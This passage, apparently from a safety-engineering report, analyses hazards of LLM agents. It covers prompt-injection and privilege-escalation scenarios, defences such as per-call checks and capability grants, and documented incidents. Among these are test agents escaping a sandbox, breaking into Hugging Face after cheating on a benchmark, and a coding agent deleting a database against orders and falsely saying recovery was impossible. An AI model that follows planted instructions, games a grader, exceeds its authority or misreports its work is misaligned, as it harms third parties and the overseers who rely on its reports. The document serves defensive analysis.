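| HR to Finance | Misusing authority already held | The agent retrieves Finance records with its own authority at the instigation of an HR employee who may not see them |
| Rogue agent | Acting under another's name | The rogue agent exports data with a legitimate agent's authority at an attacker's instigation |

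B's rights are part of the context of an unsafe control action when they determine whether the action is safe, even though causes are normally left out and B's instigation may look like one. For example, moving Bob's meeting is fine if the user requests it but unsafe if a stranger does. Emailing a private title to a non-attendee is a hazard even if nobody asked for it, so that entry doesn't need to mention B. How B reached the agent, for instance through hidden text in an invitation, still belongs in the loss scenario.

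OWASP describes an attacker who "escalates privileges from HR to Finance" through an agent with access to several company systems. Whether this is escalation depends on whose authority the analyst counts. If the agent could already read both systems, its own authority has not changed, but the attacker can now reach more data. The missing control is a check of the request against the employee's rights. If the agent was supposed to have access only to HR, but the Finance system accepted its token anyway, the agent did gain authority, and the fault lies in the limits on the token. The two cases have the same unsafe control action and the same hazard (unauthorized people can read Finance records), but they need separate loss scenarios.

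**The administrator role that stayed.** In OWASP's scenario, an attacker persuades an agent to take on temporary administrator rights for "troubleshooting". A configuration error then lets it keep them, and the attacker extracts sensitive data. This involves three unsafe control actions and two controllers:

1. The agent activates the administrator role at the attacker's instigation.
2. The access management system leaves the role active after the troubleshooting has ended.
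3. The agent exports sensitive data with the administrator's authority at the attacker's instigation.

OWASP recommends that elevated permissions expire automatically, which would deal with the second action. An attacker could still extract data before they expire, so the team also needs a control on who can activate the role. The second action is dangerous even without an attacker. A technician might have a legitimate reason to give the agent the role, and weeks later an ordinary model error could delete records the agent should no longer have had access to.

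**Delegation between two agents.** Tran-Truong and colleagues describe a user who asks one agent, the orchestrator, to summarise a confidential contract. The orchestrator passes the formatting to a second agent, the worker. A malicious clause in the contract tells the reader to send all restrictive covenants to an outside web address before formatting. Three things can go wrong:

- The worker sends the covenants to the outside address with the user's authority at the instigation of whoever planted the clause.
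- The worker creates another agent and gives it broader access than the worker itself has.
- The worker continues to act with the user's authority after the user has cancelled the task.

Tran-Truong and colleagues blame delegation that passes on authority without narrowing it. The worker needs permission to return formatted text, but not to contact outside addresses. In a control structure, the orchestrator performs a control action when it grants the worker permissions. The analyst can therefore ask whether the orchestrator grants too many permissions or withdraws them too late, even if no contract contains a malicious clause.

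Delegation can also hide who B is. In another OWASP scenario, listed under T14, an attacker passes a request back and forth between agents until one grants elevated access as if another had already checked it. Each agent sees only a request from another agent. The analyst has to trace B back to the person or document that started the chain, and the agents need to pass the identity of that source along with the request.

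### Does least privilege remove the hazard?

OWASP and many other security bodies recommend *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the permissions that it needs. It is a sound rule, but the stronger claim that it removes the confused deputy hazard rests on four premises:

1. An agent can cause the hazard only through authority that it has.
2. Every task has a smallest set of permissions that is enough to complete it.
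3. The operator can identify that set in advance and grant nothing else.
4. That set is not enough to cause the hazard.

The first premise is nearly right. The exception is harm that passes through people, as in T15 (Human Manipulation).

The second is true of a fixed procedure but less clearly true of an agent that chooses its own steps. One scheduling conflict may need only a change to the calendar, while another needs an email to a client. The smallest set is unknown until the agent has chosen, so the operator has to allow for both.

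In practice, operators often grant far more than that. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* gives the example of a vice-president of finance who asks an agent to check the day's meetings. The developer's easiest option is to give the agent the executive's own token, which also lets it read every email and open every document. This violates least privilege, so better tools for limiting tokens could fix it.

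The fourth premise is crucial, because useful agents often need both private data and contact with outsiders. The calendar agent can't resolve conflicts without both, and together they are enough for H-1. A support agent that answers customers from their records also has both. The premise does hold for some agents, such as one that only reads a public timetable.

Least privilege still limits the damage. If the calendar agent's token gives access to only one calendar, a malicious invitation can expose one person's appointments, but not the whole company's. Least privilege can also eliminate a hazard when the agent doesn't need the dangerous permission. For example, if nobody uses the HR agent for Finance work, the operator can revoke its access to Finance.

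Defenders of least privilege can reply that the operator should choose the permissions for each request rather than once for the whole agent. Most recent designs take this approach.

### Checking each call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent has and deciding whether it may make a particular call. The paper examines the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, for building agents, and Stripe's toolkit, for payments. All three can limit which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. If a model asks to change a payout account and supplies the attacker's account number in the right format, the call goes through unless the developer has added a check. The audit did not cover anything that Stripe's servers might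 do.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is an ordinary program that runs between the model and the tools. It refuses calls to any tool that its policy doesn't list. It then compares restricted inputs, such as account numbers, with lists of approved values, and checks that payments are below a limit. Some actions also require a key that prevents the agent from repeating them. If anything goes wrong during the check, ScopeGate refuses the call.

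The policy must not depend on anything the model has written, or an attacker could use the model to change the policy. A developer can easily break this rule by accident, for example by having the check compare email recipients with the event's attendee list. If `update_event` can add attendees, a planted instruction could make the agent add the attacker to the event and then send the email. The check should therefore use a list that the agent cannot edit, or ask the user to confirm new attendees.

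In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal then made 29 unauthorized attempts, all of which failed. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because the program only checked whether the amount was too high. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test, but ten are too few to show that it rarely blocks legitimate calls. If it wrongly refused a quarter of them, it would still have about a 6 per cent chance of allowing all ten.

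The same paper reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized call when the attacker presented it as necessary for the user's task. The average was 60 per cent for cheaper models and 19 per cent for leading ones. These figures count attempts in a simulated setting, not successful thefts. Mellafe Zuvic works alone and tested his own design, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Capabilities for agents

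Tran-Truong and colleagues bring Hardy's solution to agents. A trusted program, outside the model, turns the user's task into a grant, which specifies:

- who holds it
- its purpose
- the types of data covered (L)
- the permitted operations (O)
- the permitted destinations (S)
- how many times the holder may pass authority on
- whether anyone has revoked it.

A monitor then examines every action that moves data. It allows the action only if the right agent is acting for the right purpose, the operation is in O, all the data involved is in L and the destination is in S. Every earlier grant in the chain must also still be active. When one agent delegates to another, the new grant can only be narrower:

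L(child) ⊆ L(parent), O(child) ⊆ O(parent), S(child) ⊆ S(parent).

The purpose must stay within the parent's purpose, and the number of further delegations allowed must fall. In the contract example, the worker's only permitted destination is the reply to the user. The monitor blocks the request to contact the outside address but lets the formatted summary through. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it stops working.

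The developer has to design the grants carefully, because the monitor checks data types and destinations separately. Suppose a single grant allows the calendar agent to send private titles and meeting times to the user and Bob. The agent needs to show titles to the user and times to Bob, but the grant would also let it send a title to Bob. Two grants would prevent this, one for showing private details to the user and one for sending meeting times to attendees.

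Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the design on five office workflows with planted instructions. One openly available model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and another did so in 44, and the monitor blocked all of these actions. In a further study of 90 runs with longer conversations, the design cut leakage from 84 to 20 per cent, and the agents still completed all their tasks. The check took microseconds.

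Leaks through permitted destinations may account for much of the remaining 20 per cent. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor which ignores the content and amount of data can prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. For example, a coding agent may need to post review comments in a public repository. Checking its permission to post doesn't show whether a particular comment describes a security flaw that should still be secret. The proof is a more exact form of the earlier objection to least privilege, and it means that someone or something has to inspect what the agent sends as well as where it sends it.

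The guarantees also assume that the data labels and the original grant are correct. If the trusted program grants too much, even a monitor that works correctly will enforce the wrong limits.

### Separating instructions from data

Another approach prevents outside text from determining which actions the agent takes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other reads emails, documents and similar content but cannot call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every call against a security policy.

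In a calendar agent built this way, the invitation could supply data such as a start time, but it could not add a step that emails the week's events to a stranger. A false start time could still cause the agent to move the wrong meeting. The design also suits some tasks less well. If Bob replies with an unexpected question, the agent may need his words to decide what to do next, which the separation prevents.

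The table compares the measured results. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks for agents that face planted instructions.

| Design | Security | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Guaranteed for the policies it enforces | Completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% without the defence |
| ScopeGate, by Mellafe Zuvic | Blocks all 48 prepared and 29 adaptive attempts | Allows all 10 legitimate calls |
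| DelegateGuard, by Tran-Truong and colleagues | Cuts leakage from 84% to 20% in longer conversations | Completes all tasks |

The figures can't be used to rank the designs, because each team used different tasks and counted different failures. ScopeGate's perfect score concerns calls outside its policy, while DelegateGuard's 20 per cent comes from whole conversations. To choose between them for the calendar agent, an operator would have to run all three designs on the same invitations and count the private details that reach the wrong people and the attendees who never hear about a change.

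## What was lost in documented incidents

Tests on prepared tasks show how an agent could cause harm, but an analyst needs published incidents to learn what people have already lost. The analyst has to separate actual losses from tests, because security writers use words such as "attack" and "breach" for both a researcher's test and a theft from hundreds of companies.

### Demonstrations, attempts and losses

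In a *demonstrated compromise*, researchers successfully attack systems they own or have permission to test. In an *attempted compromise*, someone acts against a real target without permission, but no known loss follows. In a *realised loss*, a stakeholder loses something of value, such as private data, working records or a service.

If a researcher sends a malicious invitation to a test account and the calendar agent emails out a week of invented appointments, this is a demonstration. If a stranger sends the same invitation to a real user and the agent ignores it, this is an attempt. Loss L-1, disclosure of private information, occurs only when the stranger gets the user's real appointments.

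This section counts the copying of private data as a realised loss, even if nobody learns whether the intruder used the data. This includes copying by another company's agent, because that company then holds data it had no right to. If a report describes a break-in but not what the intruder took, the loss is unclear.

### Attacks with no known victim

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can draw on a user's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could then pass private data from its context to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, discovered the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January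 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, so EchoLeak is a demonstrated compromise. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that hidden prompts "turned copilots into silent exfiltration engines" and give EchoLeak as their example, which a reader could easily take to mean that companies lost data.

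The flaw still matters to an analyst. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks all require an agent that has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out, and the calendar agent meets all three conditions.

The GitHub leak that Doshi and colleagues cite was also a demonstration, published by the security firm Invariant Labs in May 2025. Its researchers had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so no outsider's secrets leaked.

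The attack on Amazon Q went further because it reached real users' machines. In July 2025, someone modified the public source code of Amazon's coding extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, adding instructions for the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed these instructions to users in version 1.84.0. Amazon said in its security bulletin that a syntax error kept the code from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment.

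The attempt failed by luck. The agent never made a harmful call, so the unsafe control action was Amazon's release of a version that contained a stranger's change. An analyst who looked only at the agent's tool calls would have nothing to record, although many users might have lost their files if a line of code had been written correctly.

### A deleted database and stolen tokens

The Replit case involved a real loss and no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

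Lemkin temporarily lost access to his records and had to recover them. If he had believed the agent's false report that they could not be recovered, he might have lost them permanently. An analyst should therefore record the false report as a second unsafe action, separate from the deletion, because backups would limit the damage from the deletion but would not stop a user from giving up on recovery.

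Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to their Salesforce databases. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift access tokens to enter those databases directly. Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August, and Google estimated that they might have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers exported customer records and searched them for passwords and keys to other services. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them.

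This was a large realised loss, but nobody tricked the chat assistant. The attackers became a second controller of the databases, like a thief who has copied the calendar agent's mail token. The loss would have happened even if the model had resisted every planted instruction.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online anyway, exchanged messages through an internal server, and started looking for solutions on other companies' systems. One of these companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, which the agents had inferred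 might hold the solutions.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report lists the results:

- The agents ran their own commands on 41 production machines.
- They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, code repositories, private network and messaging platform.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They downloaded a 731 MB private file from one user's account.
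- They copied a private benchmark archive, in encrypted form, into a public dataset.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later and more precise account, in which five datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmarks, were the only customer content affected. The intruders also read some operational metadata tied to search queries.

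Other organisations had smaller losses. An agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it to launch further actions. Modal's own platform remained intact. OpenAI (2026) also reports that the agents used exposed credentials to access one account on each of four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

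The agents caused real losses, but some of their actions in the same week had no known effect. A strict analysis counts these as attempts rather than losses. For example, the agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's own store with one they controlled, but OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. They also altered a private Hugging Face repository, but the change never reached production.

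OpenAI had also suffered a loss before the intrusion. Late on 4 July, agents overloaded the internal service that supplied them with software packages, and it went down. OpenAI then took it offline and rebuilt it.

People also made unsafe decisions. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test in which agents were already using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed signs. In STPA terms, a controller failed to give a stop command while agents were acting outside their limits. A control structure that included only the agents and their tools could not represent this failure.

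The intrusion didn't help the agents. Most of them already had the correct answer, which they had obtained by cheating. After reading the benchmark's published code, they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version made no such check. Some agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days because of this false belief.

### Three misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic

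OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into real systems. These six runs make up three incidents, the earliest from April.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments.

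1. *A company with the wrong name.* The fictional target had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
2. *A package on a public registry.* Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package for the fictional company to install. For about an hour, anyone could download it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.
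3. *A search for another target.* An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic reports what the models took in the first two incidents but not in the third. The third company certainly had an intruder, but what it lost is unclear.

The test instructions gave the models a false picture of their surroundings, and each model acted on it. The Mars Polar Lander accident had a similar causal chain, which began with a false sensor signal. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues the wrong aims.

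The first incident doesn't fit that explanation well. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Correct information about the internet connection might still have prevented the attack from starting, as Anthropic suggests. An analyst therefore needs two loss scenarios for this action, one in which the model wrongly believes that the target is simulated and one in which it knows the target is real and continues.

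### The cases side by side

The table puts the cases into STPA form. An asterisk means that OWASP itself lists the case under that entry, and the other entries are the closest matches based on their definitions. OpenAI's outage has its own row because the loss and the party that bore it differ from those at Hugging Face.

| Case and date | System | Unsafe control action | Loss and who bore it | Status | Entry |
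|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, reported January 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copilot passes private data to an outsider whose email it has read | None known | Demonstrated | ASI01*, T6 |
| GitHub leak, May 2025 | Agent connected to GitHub | The agent copies private information into a public repository | None; the researchers staged it | Demonstrated | ASI04*, T2 |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Coding extension | Amazon releases a version containing a stranger's destructive instructions | None known | Attempted | ASI02*, T17* |
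| Replit, July 2025 | Coding agent | The agent deletes a production database after its user has forbidden changes | Records, later recovered; the user | Realised | ASI10*, T17* |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Chat assistant linked to Salesforce | Attackers export records with Drift's authority | Business data and credentials; hundreds of companies | Realised | ASI03, T9 |
| OpenAI outage, July 2026 | Agents under test | The agents keep sending requests to a shared service until it fails | A working service; OpenAI | Realised | T4 |
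| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents under test | The agents run commands on Hugging Face's machines without its permission | Credentials, code and datasets; Hugging Face and some users | Realised | ASI10, T13 |
| Anthropic's first incident, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 under test | The agent extracts data from a real company that has not agreed to the test | Credentials and production data; an unnamed company | Realised | None close |
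| Anthropic's second incident, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 under test | The agent publishes a malicious package where outsiders will install it | Credentials; a security company | Realised | None close |
| Anthropic's third incident, 2026 | Research model under test | The agent breaks into a real company's application | Not stated; an unnamed company | Unclear | None close |

Stolen credentials appear in four of the six realised losses, often together with private data. Unlike most stolen data, a credential can be used to cause another loss. The Drift attackers searched the stolen records for more keys, and Mythos 5 used the scanning company's credentials to get further into that company's systems. An analyst who lists only "disclosure of private data" may treat a stolen password like a meeting title, even though the password's owner has to replace it before somebody uses it.

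Data destruction appears in the table twice, once as a realised loss and once as an attempt. Nothing in the table resembles loss L-2, people missing meetings that matter to them. Agents may well cause many such small losses, but people rarely report a missed meeting publicly.

**How often an attack caused a known loss.** People outside the operating company attacked a system in four of the cases: EchoLeak, the GitHub leak, Amazon Q and Drift. Only the Drift attack caused a known loss. Of the six cases that OWASP names in its Top 10 for agents, only Replit is known to have caused a user any loss. Four of the six, including Replit, are in this table. The other two are Auto-GPT, which was a demonstration, and a memory attack on Google's Gemini, apparently a researcher's demonstration on his own account.

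**Losses without an attacker steering the agent.** None of the six realised losses involved an outsider who steered the agent. Five had no outside attacker, and in the sixth, the Drift attackers bypassed the chat assistant. This doesn't show that planted instructions are harmless, because the ten cases were selected rather than sampled. The OpenAI cases also share a cause, as do the Anthropic cases, so they are not independent. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, which is also a selection, cases without an adversary make up a smaller but still large share of the real harms.

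The cases without an attacker also differ from the email to Bob. OpenAI and Anthropic had instructed their models to break into something, and both had reduced the usual safeguards. Only Replit's agent was doing ordinary work for a customer. So the 2026 cases are good evidence that agents can exceed their task without outside influence, but weak evidence about how often a calendar agent would do so.

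In the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's incidents, the losses fell mainly on organisations that had no part in the tests. The clearest example is the security company in the second Anthropic incident. Mythos 5 had not targeted the company and had no information that it existed. An analyst listing stakeholders before that test would have included Anthropic and Irregular, but probably not a firm whose scanner installs new packages automatically. If an agent can publish anything, the list of stakeholders has to include everyone who might receive what it publishes.

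### Where the entries fit badly

The Hugging Face intrusion partly fits several OWASP entries. The agents built their first message board with a shared credential that OpenAI had given them, which resembles T2 (Tool Misuse). They used other people's credentials, which suggests T3 (Privilege Compromise). SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that exposed service credentials enabled most of the intrusion once the agents could run commands. The agents also acted outside normal monitoring, as in T13 (Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems), but T13 concerns malicious or compromised agents, and nobody had compromised these.

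Neither T7 (Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors) nor T12 (Agent Communication Poisoning) fully describes the breach. T7 seems the closer match under the definition that requires no attacker, and OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. However, T7 describes a single agent with a harmful strategy, and these agents influenced one another. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. T12 covers harmful messages between agents but assumes that an attacker inserted them.

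Anthropic's incidents fit the catalogue even less well. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, which counts against T7. No outsider planted an instruction, so T6 does not apply. The false belief came from the company's own instructions, and the catalogue has no entry for that. It also has no entry for the false rule about Bob that the calendar agent's user taught it in good faith.

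MITRE's ATLAS focuses on adversaries, so it is more useful to Hugging Face's analysts, who were dealing with an intruder, than to OpenAI's. Its entry on stolen access tokens (AML.T0091.000) describes part of what happened to Hugging Face. OpenAI's analysts needed an entry for their own agents leaving a test environment, and ATLAS has none.

How an incident is classified can depend on where the intruding agent came from. When Hugging Face published its first statement on 16 July, it knew only that an autonomous agent had broken in. It wrote of an "agentic attacker" and supposed that the model behind it was either a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available one without restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents had come from its own tests. An analyst who had classified the case under attackers' agents (AML.T0103) would have had to reclassify it, although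 Hugging Face had lost the same data and credentials.

The July 2026 edition of ATLAS still grades the use of stolen access tokens as "Demonstrated", almost a year after the Drift thefts, perhaps because the attackers never interacted with the chat assistant.

The hazard, an agent acting on systems outside its authority, is much easier to name than the catalogue entry. It covers the Hugging Face intrusion and all three of Anthropic's incidents, whatever the agents believed and whoever influenced them. It also covers Replit, because Lemkin had withdrawn permission to change anything. No agent needs to be in this state, whereas some do need internet access. The hazard does not cover EchoLeak, where Copilot was authorised to read the data it passed on, so an analyst still needs H-1.

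The calendar agent can hardly get into this new state with its three tools, as long as its token gives access only to the user's calendar. But suppose the developer adds a web browser, and a colleague has pasted a link for editing Bob's calendar into an event description. The agent can't reach Bob about a conflict, so it opens the link and moves the meeting in his calendar itself. The user had asked it to resolve the conflict, and no one attacked it. An analyst who had listed the hazard would ask what stops the agent from using a link or password it happens to find. The same event fits under several headings in a catalogue, most of which would lead the analyst to look for an attacker.

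### What gets published, and by whom

Researchers publish attacks that work, and many of these researchers are employed by companies that sell protection, which helps explain why the catalogues contain so many attacks with no known victims. Some of those attacks may still have had victims. Microsoft was in a good position to check whether anyone had exploited EchoLeak, but it also had an interest in finding that nobody had. Outsiders have only Microsoft's word that nobody exploited it during the roughly four months between Aim Labs' report and the fix.

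Victims may not know that they have lost anything. When Anthropic disclosed its three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have searched its records when it did, and the incidents might have remained unknown. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems but needed OpenAI to find out whose agents were responsible. Other companies may have similar incidents in records they haven't reviewed.

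The companies also decide how much outsiders can check. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face intrusion, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7–13 July. That period includes the intrusion but not the first message board in May or the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's computer clusters on 19 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of those two events. Anthropic has not named the organisations its models broke into, and OpenAI refers to the service whose account stored the stolen data only as "Organization 1", so in these cases there is no victim's account to compare with the company's.

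Hugging Face is the exception, and its account can be compared with OpenAI's. Its first statement mentioned some internal datasets and "several credentials". OpenAI's report six weeks later added the four code repositories and the credentials for the private network and the messaging platform. Hugging Face acknowledged that its first statement was incomplete, but an analyst who rated the incident in July and never revisited it would have underestimated the loss.

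Incident databases can preserve such early versions. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward. It classifies the case as direct harm to property and organisational assets, which still holds, but describes the intruder only as an autonomous AI agent. Another entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the intrusions to misconfigured test environments, Anthropic's preferred explanation, and its summary doesn't mention the model that carried on after recognising a real target. An AI system wrote both summaries, and the monitor carries a warning that they don't represent the OECD's official views.

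Ordinary mistakes are probably the least visible cases. The Replit deletion became public because Lemkin wrote about it. If the calendar agent emailed Bob about a medical appointment, the user would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never hear of it. Attackers who steal data don't announce it either, unless they want a ransom. The published record therefore omits both harmful errors and successful attacks, and nobody knows which it omits more often.

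The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reasonably concludes that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Anthropic's review is the only one of these sources that gives a total as well as a count of incidents. It found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But the models in those tests had been told to break into something, and the result depended on a configuration error that may have affected only some of the runs. A team can use the cases to justify a loss scenario and to check its list of stakeholders, but it will have to estimate frequency from its own agent's records.

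## Rating severity by tool reach and reversibility

Once a team has traced a catalogue entry to a loss, it has to decide how severe that loss would be. A rating copied from the catalogue may not fit, because severity depends on what the team's own agent can do. Two properties matter most. *Tool reach* is how many people, records and systems one call, or a chain of calls, can affect. *Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the effects, how quickly, and with how much effort or expense.

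### Why an entry has no severity of its own

If severity measures how bad a loss is for the people who suffer it, and one catalogue entry can lead to different losses in different deployments, then nobody can rate an entry's severity before knowing which tools the agent has and what data it handles.

The first premise is mostly a matter of definition and follows established practice. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, assigns severity to a "mishap", which is close to what STPA calls a loss. The second premise is easy to check with memory poisoning (T1). A false note might make someone miss a bus if the agent only reads a public timetable, but it could lead a calendar agent with email to send a diagnosis to a stranger.

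A security team with 200 agents and no time to analyse each one can use generic severity ratings to decide where to start, provided that severity differs more between catalogue entries than within each entry. Code execution (T11) deserves a high generic rating because an attacker who can run any program can usually do whatever the agent's machine allows. Generic ratings also work when all the agents have the same tools and similar data, since one analysis covers them all. They are much less useful for T1 and T2 (Tool Misuse), where the outcome can be anything from a missed bus to published medical records.

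OWASP's scoring system for agents lists ten risks in descending order of severity, as judged by experts, and scores one example of each. Supply chain risk is eighth on the list, but its example, a malicious library that takes over the whole machine, ties for the third-highest score. A milder example would have scored lower, so the score describes the example rather than supply chain risk in general.

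### Scales for reach and reversibility

No standard appears to define these scales for agents, so the anchors below are a starting point for teams to adapt. Reach has two parts, the kind of action and its extent.

| Scale | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Read | The call brings data to the agent and changes nothing elsewhere | `list_events` |
| Action | Write | The call changes records that the user or operator controls | `update_event` |
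| Action | Send | The call passes information to someone outside their control | `send_email` |
| Action | Execute | The call runs code whose effects nobody has listed in advance | A shell |
| Extent | One record | A single item about one person or event | One appointment |
| Extent | One organisation | All the records that one user or company keeps in a system | A whole calendar |
| Extent | The public | People with no connection to the user or operator | Everyone who downloads a published package |
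| Reversibility | In minutes | Someone can restore the earlier state at almost no cost | Changing a future meeting back |
| Reversibility | At a cost | Someone can repair most of the damage with money or work | Restoring a deleted database from a backup |
| Reversibility | Never | Nobody can restore what the stakeholder had | Disclosing a diagnosis |

Analysts should classify a tool by what its calls can do rather than by its name. A web browser can send data as well as read it, because the address it requests can contain private text. `update_event` writes to the user's copy of an event, and it also sends data if other attendees can see the new description.

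Reversibility refers to whether the loss can be undone. Deleting the email about the medical appointment from the user's outbox takes seconds, but it doesn't undo the disclosure, because Bob still knows about the appointment.

The kind of action helps the analyst work out the extent and reversibility, which together give the severity:

| Extent | Reversible in minutes | Reversible at a cost | Never reversible |
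|---|---|---|---|
| One record | Minor | Moderate | Serious |
| One organisation | Moderate | Serious | Severe |
| The public | Serious | Severe | Severe |

The table gives the disclosure of a lunch record and a diagnosis record the same rating because each involves a single record and can't be undone. The analyst should therefore base the rating on the most sensitive record that the system is likely to hold. If the worst plausible disclosure is a lunch record, the team can lower the rating and write down why.

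### Undoing a mistake in time

Reversibility is easy to confuse with detection time, which is how long it takes someone to notice the problem. Suppose that on Monday the agent wrongly moves Thursday's noon meeting to three o'clock. The user can change it back in a minute. If the user notices on Wednesday, nobody loses anything, but if the user notices on Friday, someone has already missed the meeting. To prevent the loss, a team needs

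time to notice + time to undo < time until the loss.

The two need separate entries in the hazard log because they call for different controls. A daily summary of calendar changes would shorten the time to notice, which is enough for most wrongly moved meetings, but it would not help with the email to Bob, who may read it within two minutes. For email, the developer could hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, so the user can cancel. Slow detection can also increase the extent of a loss, since a false note affects more meetings the longer it stays in memory.

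The software vendor TinyFish has proposed a related measure, "commit distance", for how far a consequence travels before someone can still interrupt it. TinyFish contrasts this with schemes that base the level of oversight on how autonomous an agent is. The contrast is useful because two agents may be equally free to act without approval, but the user has time to intervene only with the one that saves drafts instead of sending them.

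### The calendar agent with and without email

The ratings below compare two versions of the calendar agent. One has only `list_events` and `update_event`, and the other also has `send_email`. In both, `update_event` is assumed to change only the user's own copy of an event.

| Cause | Tools | Worst loss | Extent | Reversible | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | Without email | A false note makes the agent move meeting after meeting, and people miss them (L-2) | Whole calendar | At a cost | Serious |
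| T2 Tool Misuse | Without email | A planted instruction makes the agent overwrite every event, and people miss meetings (L-2) | Whole calendar | At a cost | Serious |
| T1 Memory Poisoning | With email | A false note makes the agent send private titles to a stranger with every change (L-1) | Whole calendar | Never | Severe |
| T2 Tool Misuse | With email | A planted instruction makes the agent email all events to a stranger (L-1) | Whole calendar | Never | Severe |
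| Model error, no entry | With email | The agent tells Bob about the medical appointment (L-1) | One record | Never | Serious |

As the central argument predicts, T1 and T2 have the same severity within each version, and adding one tool raises it for both. The two entries still differ in how likely they are and how long they go unnoticed, which are separate from severity.

Severity can depend as much on the data as on the tools. The first two rows are marked "at a cost" because people can usually reschedule a missed meeting. If the calendar includes a court hearing or a job interview, the loss may be permanent, and both rows become Severe even without an email tool.

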